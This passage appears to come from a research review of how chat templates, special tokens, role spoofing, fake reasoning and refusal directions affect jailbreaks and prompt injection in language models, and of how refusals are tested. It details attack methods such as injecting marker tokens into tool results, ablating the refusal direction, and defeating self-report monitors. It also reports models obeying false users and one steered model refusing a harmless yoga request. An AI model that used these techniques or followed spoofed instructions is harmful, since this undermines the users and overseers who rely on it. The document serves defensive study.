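Removing the template usually weakened safety much more than replacing it. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to half of the requests without a template and to almost none with ChatML. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another. A likely reason is that an unfamiliar template still looks like a conversation in which an assistant replies, while a bare request looks like any other text to continue. The open models' tokenizers split ChatML's markers into ordinary tokens, so refusals under ChatML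 can't have depended on special tokens alone. A model may still settle on a refusal at the template's last tokens, which the next section examines.

Vicuna is an exception, since it did almost as badly with ChatML as with no template. It has the same vocabulary as Llama-2, so how the tokenizer splits the markers doesn't explain the difference. GPT-3.5 also did as badly with Vicuna's simple template (77.7%) as with none.

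The choice of judge affected the results. When the researchers counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, the rate for Vicuna without a template was 90.6% instead of 40.4%. Many of these answers may have been harmless continuations of the request.

Removing the template also raised the average probability of the first ten tokens of a harmful answer by a factor of about ten billion. A tenfold increase at each token is enough to produce this figure, and the resulting probability could still be negligible, as it would be after a rise from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. A more informative result is that the success rate of GPTFuzzer's jailbreak prompts on Llama-2 rose from 7.3% to 83.3% without the template.

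Most customers of commercial services can't change the prompt format. Jiang and colleagues could test GPT-3.5 without its template only because Microsoft's Azure service let customers write the whole prompt themselves.

#### The cost of training against it

The researchers tried several defences on Vicuna. A reminder to be responsible and a decoding method that favours refusals both lowered some attack success rates, but message overflow still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on manipulated harmful requests paired with a stock refusal (adversarial training) worked much better.

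| Training | No template | ChatML | Overflow | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% | 6.28 |
| 5 passes through the data | 2.6% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 6.15 |
| 20 passes through the data | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 6.02 |

MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions over several turns. Jiang and colleagues call the drop in score from 6.28 to 6.02 significant and compare it to the gap between a large and a small Llama 2 model. They conclude that developers have to trade safety against helpfulness.

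The evidence for this trade-off is weak. It comes from one model and one benchmark, and helpfulness fell by a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Versions trained with harmless examples mixed into the data scored from 5.26 to 6.36. The highest-scoring version was more helpful than the original model but still gave harmful answers to a third of the requests in ChatML format. The least helpful version still gave harmful answers to half of the overflow requests. Adversarial training can therefore make a model less helpful, but the less helpful versions were not reliably safer.

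### When message text becomes a special token

Some software lets text in a message produce real special tokens. In *Virtual Context*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) used this to strengthen existing jailbreaks. They put the token that separates the user's text from the model's answer inside the user's message, so that the model would treat the text after it as its own and continue it. They report an average improvement of about 40% across four jailbreak methods, but the effect varied widely. On GPT-4, the success rate of GCG strings rose from 0% to 74%, while on GPT-3.5 the success rate of another jailbreak fell from 90% to 67%. Outsiders can't see how a commercial tokenizer processes a message, so we don't know whether these two models received a real special token.

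In September 2026, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much a real special token adds to the same characters. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step calls the tool the attacker named. The researchers surrounded each instruction with false markers and gave every model two versions. In one, the markers became real special tokens, and in the other the tokenizer split them into ordinary ones. The text was identical. A third version used plain labels such as "System:". These are the success rates on 400 cases in which the instruction would cause direct harm:

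| Model | Real special tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Splitting the markers makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might itself affect the result, so the researchers also tested prompts that kept the special tokens but had the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. The extra tokens changed the success rates by less than two percentage points.

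On three of the four models, most of the attack's strength came from the special tokens. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the imitation markers did slightly worse than plain labels. Qwen3-8B was the exception, apparently because it reasons before it acts. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with special tokens rose slightly. It seems the model could work out from the text that a new message had begun, but often only by reasoning about it.

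Zhan and colleagues also replaced only the markers' input vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the markers in Llama-3.1. When they used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker, the attack succeeded 58.4% of the time. When they used the vector of an unrelated special token, it succeeded 96.1% of the time, almost as often as with the correct marker, so the effect doesn't depend on the particular marker.

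In each of three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the fine-tuned version responded more strongly to real markers. This suggests that fine-tuning a base model into an assistant also teaches it to treat the markers as authoritative. However, the experiments measured whether agents follow hidden instructions, not whether models refuse harmful requests.

#### Keeping special tokens out of messages

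The fix is to ensure that only the template can insert special tokens. The tokenizer encodes each message separately, using only ordinary tokens, and the software then adds the template's special tokens around it. If the software instead joins the messages and template into one string before tokenizing, the tokenizer can't distinguish a typed marker from one the template added.

When Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM, a common program for serving open models, it converted marker names in user messages and tool results into real special tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that prevents this, but only for tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. The markers around tool results are often not declared special. The 400 most downloaded chat models used 67 different configurations, and 33 of these, covering 255 models, left the tool-result markers unprotected. False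 messages built only from unprotected markers succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the markers were encoded as special tokens than when the same text was encoded as ordinary tokens.

Zhan and colleagues describe an encoder that closes this gap without retraining. They warn that some simpler fixes fail without an error message. One seems to work on the marker names a developer would probably test, but it deletes emoji and some spaces from ordinary messages.

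Correct parsing protects a service from its users and from the web pages its agents read. But it controls only which tokens reach the model, not how the model interprets them. When the researchers let the attacker adapt to the repair, the success rate came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the rate without the repair. This fits Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that stripping special tokens does not remove the weakness.

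### Ordinary text that imitates the markers

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested false markers on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel. The average success rate of injected instructions on six open-weight models rose from 5.18% to 32.05% when the tool output contained markers in the format of the model's own template. The study doesn't separate real special tokens from imitations, so the increase may come partly from software that converted the marker names into real tokens.

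In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested only imitations of role and turn markers. They call the attack role spoofing because text in a tool result is made to look like a message from the user. The tool results could contain the names of special tokens, but only as ordinary text.

An agent may decline some tasks no matter who asks. The researchers therefore measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user requested it, and compared this with the rate when the request came from a false user in a tool result. On AgentDojo's office tasks, the rates were:

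| Model | False user | Real user | False user's rate as a share of the real user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63% |

Opus 5's share exceeds 100% by an amount within the margin of error. Four of the six models followed the false user's instructions almost as often as the real user's.

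The researchers also built a simpler test with 24 tasks, such as forwarding an email or changing a thermostat, any of which could come from the user or the attacker. The false user succeeded 100% of the time with GPT-5.4 and both Claude Opus models, more than 98% with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 72.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These rates are much higher than most that Zhan and colleagues measured for imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues say the attack works on modern models when implemented correctly, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

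In the main AgentDojo test, the attacker could put any characters into the tool result. With the benchmark's default formatting, which alters some characters, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.4 still obeyed the false user 87% as often as the real one. With another common format, both models obeyed the false user about 83% as often as the real one. Formatting can therefore block a particular attack but isn't a dependable defence.

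#### Imitating the model's own reasoning

Role spoofing doesn't by itself overcome safety training, because a model that obeys text posing as a user's message may still refuse whatever it would refuse from a real user. Ye and colleagues tested refusals more directly by adding text to a user message. The added text imitated a model's own reasoning, contained an argument for complying with the request, and needed no role or turn markers.

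The experiment tested 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Without the false reasoning, at most 4% of requests succeeded on any model. With it, the success rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two open-weight GPT-OSS models, and between 17% and 52% for three GPT-5 models.

Absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), but rewriting the same arguments in a different style reduced the average success rate from 61% to 10%. The models apparently treated the text as their own reasoning, which they normally act on without rechecking it. Struppek and colleagues found something similar when they wrote text directly into the reasoning, but here the text stayed inside the user's message.

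### Which clues the models rely on

To look for the cause inside the models, Ye and colleagues placed identical passages of web text between the markers for each role. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to identify the role. Because the text was the same for every role, the probes could only learn how the markers affected the activations.

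When GPT-OSS-20B read a short conversation about gardening, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation inside user markers. In four models, text written like a user's message still scored 76% to 88% as user text when it was inside tool markers. The models seem to represent a role's style and its markers in much the same way, and style can outweigh the marker when the two conflict.

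These scores also predicted whether attacks would work. Among 626 attempts that added false reasoning, 9% succeeded in the group whose added text scored lowest as reasoning on the probe, compared with 90% in the highest-scoring group.

Edelman and colleagues found that false markers, as well as style, can mislead models about where text came from. They showed models a conversation and asked whether a short phrase in it came from a tool result. In one version, the text had a misleading style but no false markers. In the other, the messages were random web text with false markers, so only the markers could mislead. Gemini 3.6 Flash made almost no mistakes with misleading style but failed with false markers, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style. The results changed with the wording of the question, so the contrast between the models is tentative.

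#### Training against one kind of imitation

If a model relies on several unreliable clues, training against one may only make it depend more on another. Edelman and colleagues observed this in a very small transformer that they trained in stages, like a chat model. It first learned to identify speakers by the content of their messages. After training on examples with misleading content, it relied on markers instead, but didn't distinguish real ones from imitations.

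They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against misleading style and the other against false markers. These are the shares of correct answers to the question about who wrote a phrase:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading style | Trained against false markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
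| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The test imitations were not in the training data, so each copy had learned something general about one kind of false clue. But almost none of it carried over to the other kind.

The researchers' mathematical analysis helps explain this. If the training conversations contain no false markers, a model that treats every marker as genuine makes the same predictions on them as one that accepts only real special tokens, so training can't favour either model. Safety training has a similar gap when its examples never show how to continue after a harmful opening.

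### Detecting a false role

The software that runs a model always has a record of which messages came from tools, so a monitor can compare a message's true role with the role the model seems to assign it.

The simplest check is to ask the model who wrote a passage. This caught every injection in a test on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, but it requires extra computation and is easy to defeat. When the attacker also tried to influence the model's answer to this question, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

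Edelman and colleagues trained similar probes to those of Ye and colleagues, but on whole conversations rather than single messages. The probes worked best when these conversations consisted of random tokens inside the real template, so that the markers were the main clue to who was speaking. The monitor flags a tool result if a probe classifies any part of it as written by someone else.

On both models, the probes detected over 99% of injections, including those the direct question failed to catch, and raised no false alarms. They also did better than classifiers trained on examples of real injections. The test counted only injections that had worked on the model at least once in eight runs.

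The probe raised no false alarms on about 2,150 clean runs and conversations, but the true rate could still be around one in a thousand. That could be a nuisance for a service that handles millions of tool results. The attackers in these tests also weren't trying to deceive the probe.

The monitor needs access to the model's activations, so a company that only rents a model through an API can't add it. It also misses injections that aren't disguised as coming from someone else, such as instructions to the agent written openly on a web page. The model can correctly identify the source of such instructions and still follow them.

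## Where in the sequence and the network refusal is decided

Behavioural tests change a model's input or its sampling and observe the answer. Interpretability research examines the model's activations, also called hidden representations, which it computes between input and answer. Activations may differ between refused and answered requests without causing the refusal, but if changing an activation makes the refusal disappear, that activation is at least part of the cause.

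### One direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a cause in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation for harmful instructions) − (mean activation for harmless instructions)

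A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the harmful average is (6, 5) and the harmless average is (2, 2). The difference is (4, 3), an arrow of length 5. An activation of (7, 4) extends 8 units in the arrow's direction. Removing the direction subtracts those 8 units and leaves (0.6, −0.8), the part at right angles to the arrow. Adding the arrow to a harmless activation of (2, 1) gives (6, 4), which is close to the harmful average.

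Each combination of a layer and a template token after the instruction gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal most reduced the probability of the tokens that usually begin the model's refusals. Adding the direction also had to cause refusals, and removing it had to barely change the model's predictions on harmless instructions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block a particular opening word.

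Removing the chosen direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers got the same effect as removal by editing a model's parameters so that it could no longer use the direction. These are attack success rates on 159 HarmBench requests:

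| Model | Original model | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

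Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal, but the Llama 2 results with a system prompt don't fully support this. With the default prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the edited 70B model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests, so something other than this direction must have kept most of its answers harmless. The researchers also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

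### Several directions but little redundancy

Later studies found more than one direction that affects refusal. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that extends the single direction to multi-dimensional "concept cones". A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts. On this view, the difference of means is one useful direction among many.

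Having several refusal directions doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Suppose refusal involves three directions. An attack has to suppress all three if any one of them is enough to produce a refusal, but only one if refusal needs all three.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models have the second weakness. When they removed the difference-of-means direction from four models, the attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts rose sharply. They call such models "fail-open" because the models comply when one part of the refusal mechanism fails. They then train models that can refuse through several independent directions.

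The removal experiment may make the dependence look greater than it is, because directions can overlap, and removing one everywhere can then weaken others too. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 (1 means they point the same way), removing one shortens the other to 60% of its length.

Coalson and Hong also measured the direction under six kinds of jailbreak. All six reduced it, by up to 83%, and they infer that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing it. Unlike the removal experiment, this result is only a correlation. The direction is defined as the difference between prompts that models refuse and prompts that they answer, so any prompt that gets an answer will probably show less of it, whatever the reason the model answered. A stronger test would restore the direction to its usual level during a jailbreak and check whether the model refuses again.

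### The template tokens before the answer

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal directions from the model's activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the answer, such as the marker that starts the assistant's turn. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches these tokens, and they are the same for every request, so they are a convenient place for it to learn to trigger a refusal.

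Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested how much these tokens matter by leaving them out. The table shows how often three models refused harmful AdvBench requests.

| Model | With the closing template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

All three models refused less often without the tokens, but each still refused more than half of the requests. The template therefore strengthens refusals but is not their only source. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so some answers not counted as refusals may have been harmless.

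Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, examined where the last token of the prompt gets its information. In six models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families, harmful requests shifted attention from the instruction towards the template. For example, one part of Llama-3-8B attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the role name "assistant" in a harmful one.

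A shift in attention is only a correlation, so the researchers also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They paired harmful and harmless instructions of the same length. During the harmful run, they replaced what the last token read from either the template or the instruction with what it read in the harmless run. Replacing what it read from the template moved the model strongly towards compliance, even when they changed only a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Replacing what it read from the instruction had much less effect in most models. To save time, they scored this test with a probe that predicts compliance instead of using full answers.

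The template's tokens are identical for every request, so any information they contain about harm must come from the instruction. They already contained that information by the time of the patch. The experiment shows where the model reads the decision from, but the model may first detect the harm earlier.

Leong and colleagues then tested full answers. They left each harmful request unchanged, but while the model wrote its answer, they replaced the activations at the template tokens with activations from harmless requests. Models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, or more often. The method worked especially well on the Llama 3 models, which resisted some of those jailbreaks. This is the strongest evidence that the template matters, but because the replacement continued throughout the answer, the test can't show whether the template matters only for the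 first few words.

Some evidence also suggests less reliance on the template. Arditi and colleagues found that, in the smallest Qwen model, the eight attention heads contributing most to the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction itself. Models may differ in how much they rely on the template.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so comparing the two groups can't separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template.

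At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled, on average, the harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request resembled the harmless ones. This grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B but only in later layers of Llama-2-7B.

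The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The two were nearly unrelated in Llama-2-7B, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. In Llama-3-8B, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

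Another experiment tested whether the two directions do different things by asking the model whether a request could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise, so a harmless request should get "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed Qwen2-7B towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The two directions therefore affected the answer differently, although both had caused refusals in the ordinary task.

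This is causal evidence that the directions differ, but what the refusal direction represents is less clear. It might only make negative words such as "No" more likely. If so, it could hide a change in the model's assessment of harm, because "No" is also the answer for a harmless request.

GCG strings and jailbreak templates often reduced the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording, however, sometimes made the models represent the request as harmless. Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance made the models accept harmful requests but hardly changed the harm signal.

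However, the models didn't always detect harm. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to classify harmful requests that the models had answered without a jailbreak. It identified 93.9% of these requests as harmful in Llama-2-7B, but only 59.3% in Llama-3-8B and 54.6% in Qwen2-7B. Some of the misses may be due to the threshold, which the researchers did not tune. Still, many failures in the two newer models may occur because the models don't detect the harm, and strengthening the link between detection and refusal would not fix those.

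### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

Liu and colleagues tested whether refusal works like a switch, in which case turning it on should be about as easy as turning it off. They used ordinary two-choice questions, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. One prompt told the model to answer with A or B, and the other told it to withhold the answer. Both prompts had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy activations from either one to the other.

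The model refused every time, but a simple probe always recovered the withheld answer from its activations. The table shows the results of patching.

| Activations copied | Positions changed | Correct answer given | Explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the answering run into the refusing run | Last token | 100% | 50% |
| From the refusing run into the answering run | Last token | 50% | 0% |
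| From the refusing run into the answering run | Last three tokens | 0% | 84% |

The researchers scored answers and refusals separately, so an output could count as both, as half of the outputs in the first row did. Changing activations at one position was enough to make the model answer, but producing a refusal required changing them at several positions.

To test whether any instruction that overrides a question has this effect, Liu and colleagues compared refusal with an instruction to give the wrong option. For that instruction, a patch at one position worked in both directions, so the asymmetry has something to do with refusing. Length may be the reason. An answer of A or B is a single token, but a refusal is a whole sentence, and the model has to keep writing it even though the rest of the prompt is still a request for an answer.

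They also scored how often the model's internal preference favoured the correct option, and report 1.0 after releasing the answer and 0.5 after the reverse patch. This measurement is harder to interpret, because 0.5 is both the chance rate on a two-way choice and their score for an unaltered refusal. The reverse patch may have removed the model's preference for the correct answer without making it write a refusal. If so, suppressing an answer is easier than the gap between the two scores suggests, and producing the refusal is the hard part.

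The study also casts doubt on how well a single direction can control refusal. Across 256 pairs of prompts, one shared direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the squared length of the difference between refusing and answering, depending on the layer. Yet adding or removing this direction had almost no effect in the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. In a Gemma 4 model, removing it could restore the answer, but adding it did not produce an explicit refusal.

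Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, caused refusals in all 13 of their models by adding a direction. They added it at every token of the prompt, while Liu and colleagues changed only selected positions. The tasks also differ, since withholding a multiple-choice answer when instructed is different from refusing because of safety training. However, Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with real harmful requests, where patching restored refusals mainly in earlier layers.

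### Which small changes this explains

In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Prefilling places the opening of the answer after the whole prompt, so it can't change any activation in the request or the template. The template tokens carry the same refusal signal as they would before an ordinary refusal, yet the model often continues the harmful answer. A strong signal in the template is therefore not enough to make the model refuse once the answer has begun.

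Sampling settings also don't change this signal, because they act only on the final logits. The refusal direction helps explain why a refusal is the most probable opening, but sampling can still produce a different one.

EOS tokens come after the question and before the closing template tokens, so they can't change the activation at the last token of the question, where Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signal of harm. They can affect only how the model uses that signal at later tokens. The extra space that Lin and colleagues tested comes after the template, and the model predicts its first word from that position. In both cases, the model could recognise the request as harmful and still not refuse it. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' account of a boundary if the boundary separates refusing from answering, rather than harmful requests from harmless ones.

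No experiment described here measured the refusal direction after adding EOS tokens. The closest is a test of GCG by Arditi and colleagues on the smallest Qwen model. They compared 128 harmful instructions alone, with a GCG string appended, and with a random string of the same length appended. The refusal direction stayed strong with random strings but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the GCG string. The heads that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the GCG string.

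Adding random strings didn't weaken refusal in this model, so extra tokens alone weren't enough to do so. The direct test of EOS tokens lacked this control. But the experiment covers only one model and one GCG string, and the evidence about the change in the direction is again correlational. EOS tokens may also work differently from GCG strings, since Yu and colleagues found that EOS tokens attract much less attention.

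Results with changed templates also limit this explanation. Llama-3-8B hardly ever gave a harmful answer when Jiang and colleagues replaced its template with ChatML. If the model's decision to refuse depends on the template tokens, unfamiliar tokens that mark the start of an answer must be able to play the same role.

### Answer depth or a single pathway

The answer-depth explanation is about where in an answer safety training acts, while the single-pathway explanation is about how many independent internal routes lead to a refusal. Both predict that a model will fail if it can't begin with its usual refusal. They also share some evidence, because Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by its effect on the first token.

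A model could have one of these weaknesses without the other. If it checked for harm throughout its answer but always through the same feature, it would resist prefilling but fail when an attack suppressed that feature. If it had several independent mechanisms for refusing that all affected only the opening of the answer, it would still refuse when one feature was suppressed, but prefilling would bypass them all.

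*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence about what happens after a harmful opening. Its experiments inserted the template's assistant-header tokens partway through an answer. Activations at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless answers, more clearly as the answers got longer. The signal was much weaker in the tokens the model had written itself. Inserting the header could also stop a harmful answer at any depth. The model therefore still has information about harm deep into the answer but doesn't normally act on it. However, the header also marks the start of a new answer, which gives the model another chance to refuse at the first word, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

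Leong and colleagues detected harmful text without inserting a header. The probes they had trained at the template also worked fairly well on the first 50 tokens of Llama-3-8B's answers. When a probe detected harm, they added the harm signal back into the model's activations. This reduced the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak, from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma-2-9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3-8B. The model can therefore still respond to such a signal at later tokens. But adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the success of this repair doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked by removing the signal.

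A more decisive experiment would use a model trained to recover from harmful openings, as in the work of Qi and colleagues. Researchers would prefill a harmful opening, remove the refusal direction only at the answer's tokens, and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction. If the model no longer recovered, the training would have extended the existing refusal pathway further into the answer, whereas continued recovery would mean that later refusals use a separate pathway. The researchers would also need to recompute the direction from answers in which the model starts to comply and then refuses, because stopping partway through an answer may not use the same direction as refusing at the start.

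The reverse test would take an ordinary model and restore the refusal direction to its usual strength just after a harmful opening. If the model then refused, that would mean the pathway still works at that point but is normally inactive. If it continued the harmful answer, its later predictions would no longer depend on the pathway, and protecting the refusal direction from suppression would do little against prefilling.

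## How these weaknesses are tested

A common way to test a model's refusals is to send each harmful request once, use greedy decoding, and count the harmful answers. This takes little compute and is nearly repeatable, but it shows only one of the responses the model could give. Suppose that after a certain request, one model has a 40% chance of a compliant opening and another has a one-in-a-million chance. If a refusal is the most likely opening for both, greedy decoding produces a refusal from each, and the two models get the same score.

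On average, greedy answers are no less harmful than sampled ones. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found that 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single sampled answers were harmful, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063). But one greedy answer gives no information about the model's other likely answers. A better test needs several answers per request, stated decoding settings, a control for the number of tries, a judge that people have checked, and some evidence that the harmful answers would be useful to an attacker.

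### How many answers to draw

Larsen sampled Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly. The table shows how often the label from one or three answers matched the majority label in a fuller sample. The fuller sample had five answers at each single temperature and 20 when temperatures were mixed.

| Answers drawn | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
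| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

Ten answers generated at mixed temperatures reached 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends generating one answer with greedy decoding, three at a low temperature, and more at higher temperatures.

These sample sizes are enough to find a model's usual response, but rare failures need many more. If a model refuses a request 18 times out of 20, the most common label is "refusal", and a single refusal counts as agreement. When n independent answers to a request are all harmless, the true chance of a harmful answer could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

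1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 45% for five answers, 5.8% for 50 and about 1% for 300.

### Searching for a harmful answer

Random sampling finds rare answers slowly because most samples repeat the usual refusal. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directed search instead. It defines the "jailbreak oracle problem" as determining, for a given model, request, decoding method and judge, whether there is an answer that the judge would label harmful and that the model would produce with at least a certain probability.

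A fixed probability would not work as the threshold, because the probability of an exact text shrinks with every token. The threshold for an answer of n tokens is therefore

τ(n) = ε × L(n)

where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary answer. Lin, Suri and colleagues estimated it from answers to harmless requests. The tester chooses ε, which sets how much less likely than ordinary text a harmful answer may be. Most of the experiments used 10⁻⁴. If ordinary 20-token texts had an average probability of one in a million, a harmful 20-token answer would count if its probability was at least one in ten billion.

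Greedy decoding produces only one answer to check. Top-k sampling with a k of 10 allows up to 10²⁰ answers of 20 tokens, too many to list. The researchers' program, BOA, therefore searches in two phases. It first draws ten answers in the normal way and stops if one is harmful and has a probability above a set threshold. Otherwise it explores a tree of partial answers, in which each branch adds a possible next token. It generates some continuations of a partial answer, uses a judge model to score how far they fulfil the request, and extends the most promising branches first. Over the first 20 tokens it gives unlikely tokens a better chance than usual, because earlier work had found that safety training mainly affects those positions. The search ends when it finds a harmful answer, when no branch above the threshold remains, or after ten minutes.

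The researchers tested eight open models on 128 requests, using each model's default decoding settings. For comparison, they sampled random answers until they had processed as many tokens as BOA. The table shows the share of requests for which each method found a harmful answer.

| Model | Random sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
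| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The search found failure rates from 7.03% for Llama 2 to 95.31% for Vicuna. On six of the eight models, though, it added less than four percentage points to what random sampling had found. For Llama 2, it found failures on nine requests, compared with five for random sampling. A tester without such a program can therefore find most of the same failures by sampling repeatedly.

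The table compares the models at their default settings, which differ, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Gemma 3 ran at a temperature of 1 and the Llama models at 0.6, which may explain part of Gemma's higher rate.

#### The effect of the decoding method

Llama 3.1 8B uses top-p sampling by default, with a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6. When Lin, Suri and colleagues switched to top-k sampling, the discovery rate rose from 24.22% to over 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Top-k always keeps k tokens, even when a refusal is so likely that top-p would discard every alternative.

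For 30 of the 128 requests, the search found a harmful answer under the alternative settings but not under the defaults. The researchers suggest that developers may have fitted safety training too closely to the default settings. Top-p filtering could also produce this pattern without such fitting. When a model is very likely to refuse, a strict top-p removes the unlikely openings that could lead to a harmful answer.

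They also ran the search on prompts from existing attacks, including TAP, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. With TAP's prompts, Qwen 3 gave a harmful answer to 13.28% of requests under greedy decoding, while the search found harmful answers for 46.88%. A greedy test can therefore miss many harmful answers, but it checks only one answer per request, while the search checks a great many. TAP's contribution is better measured by comparing the 46.88% with the 21.1% that the same search found for unaltered requests, a difference of about 26 percentage points.

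#### What a search result means

A successful search proves that a harmful answer exists, but doesn't measure how often users would see one. Lin, Suri and colleagues say an ε of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to one harmful answer in 10,000 generations. That would be true only if ordinary answers had a probability of one. In the example above, the harmful answer might appear once in ten billion generations.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model had a million different harmful answers, each with a probability of one in 100 million, users would have a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. With a threshold of one in ten million, the correct answer to the oracle problem would still be no, because no single answer reaches the threshold.

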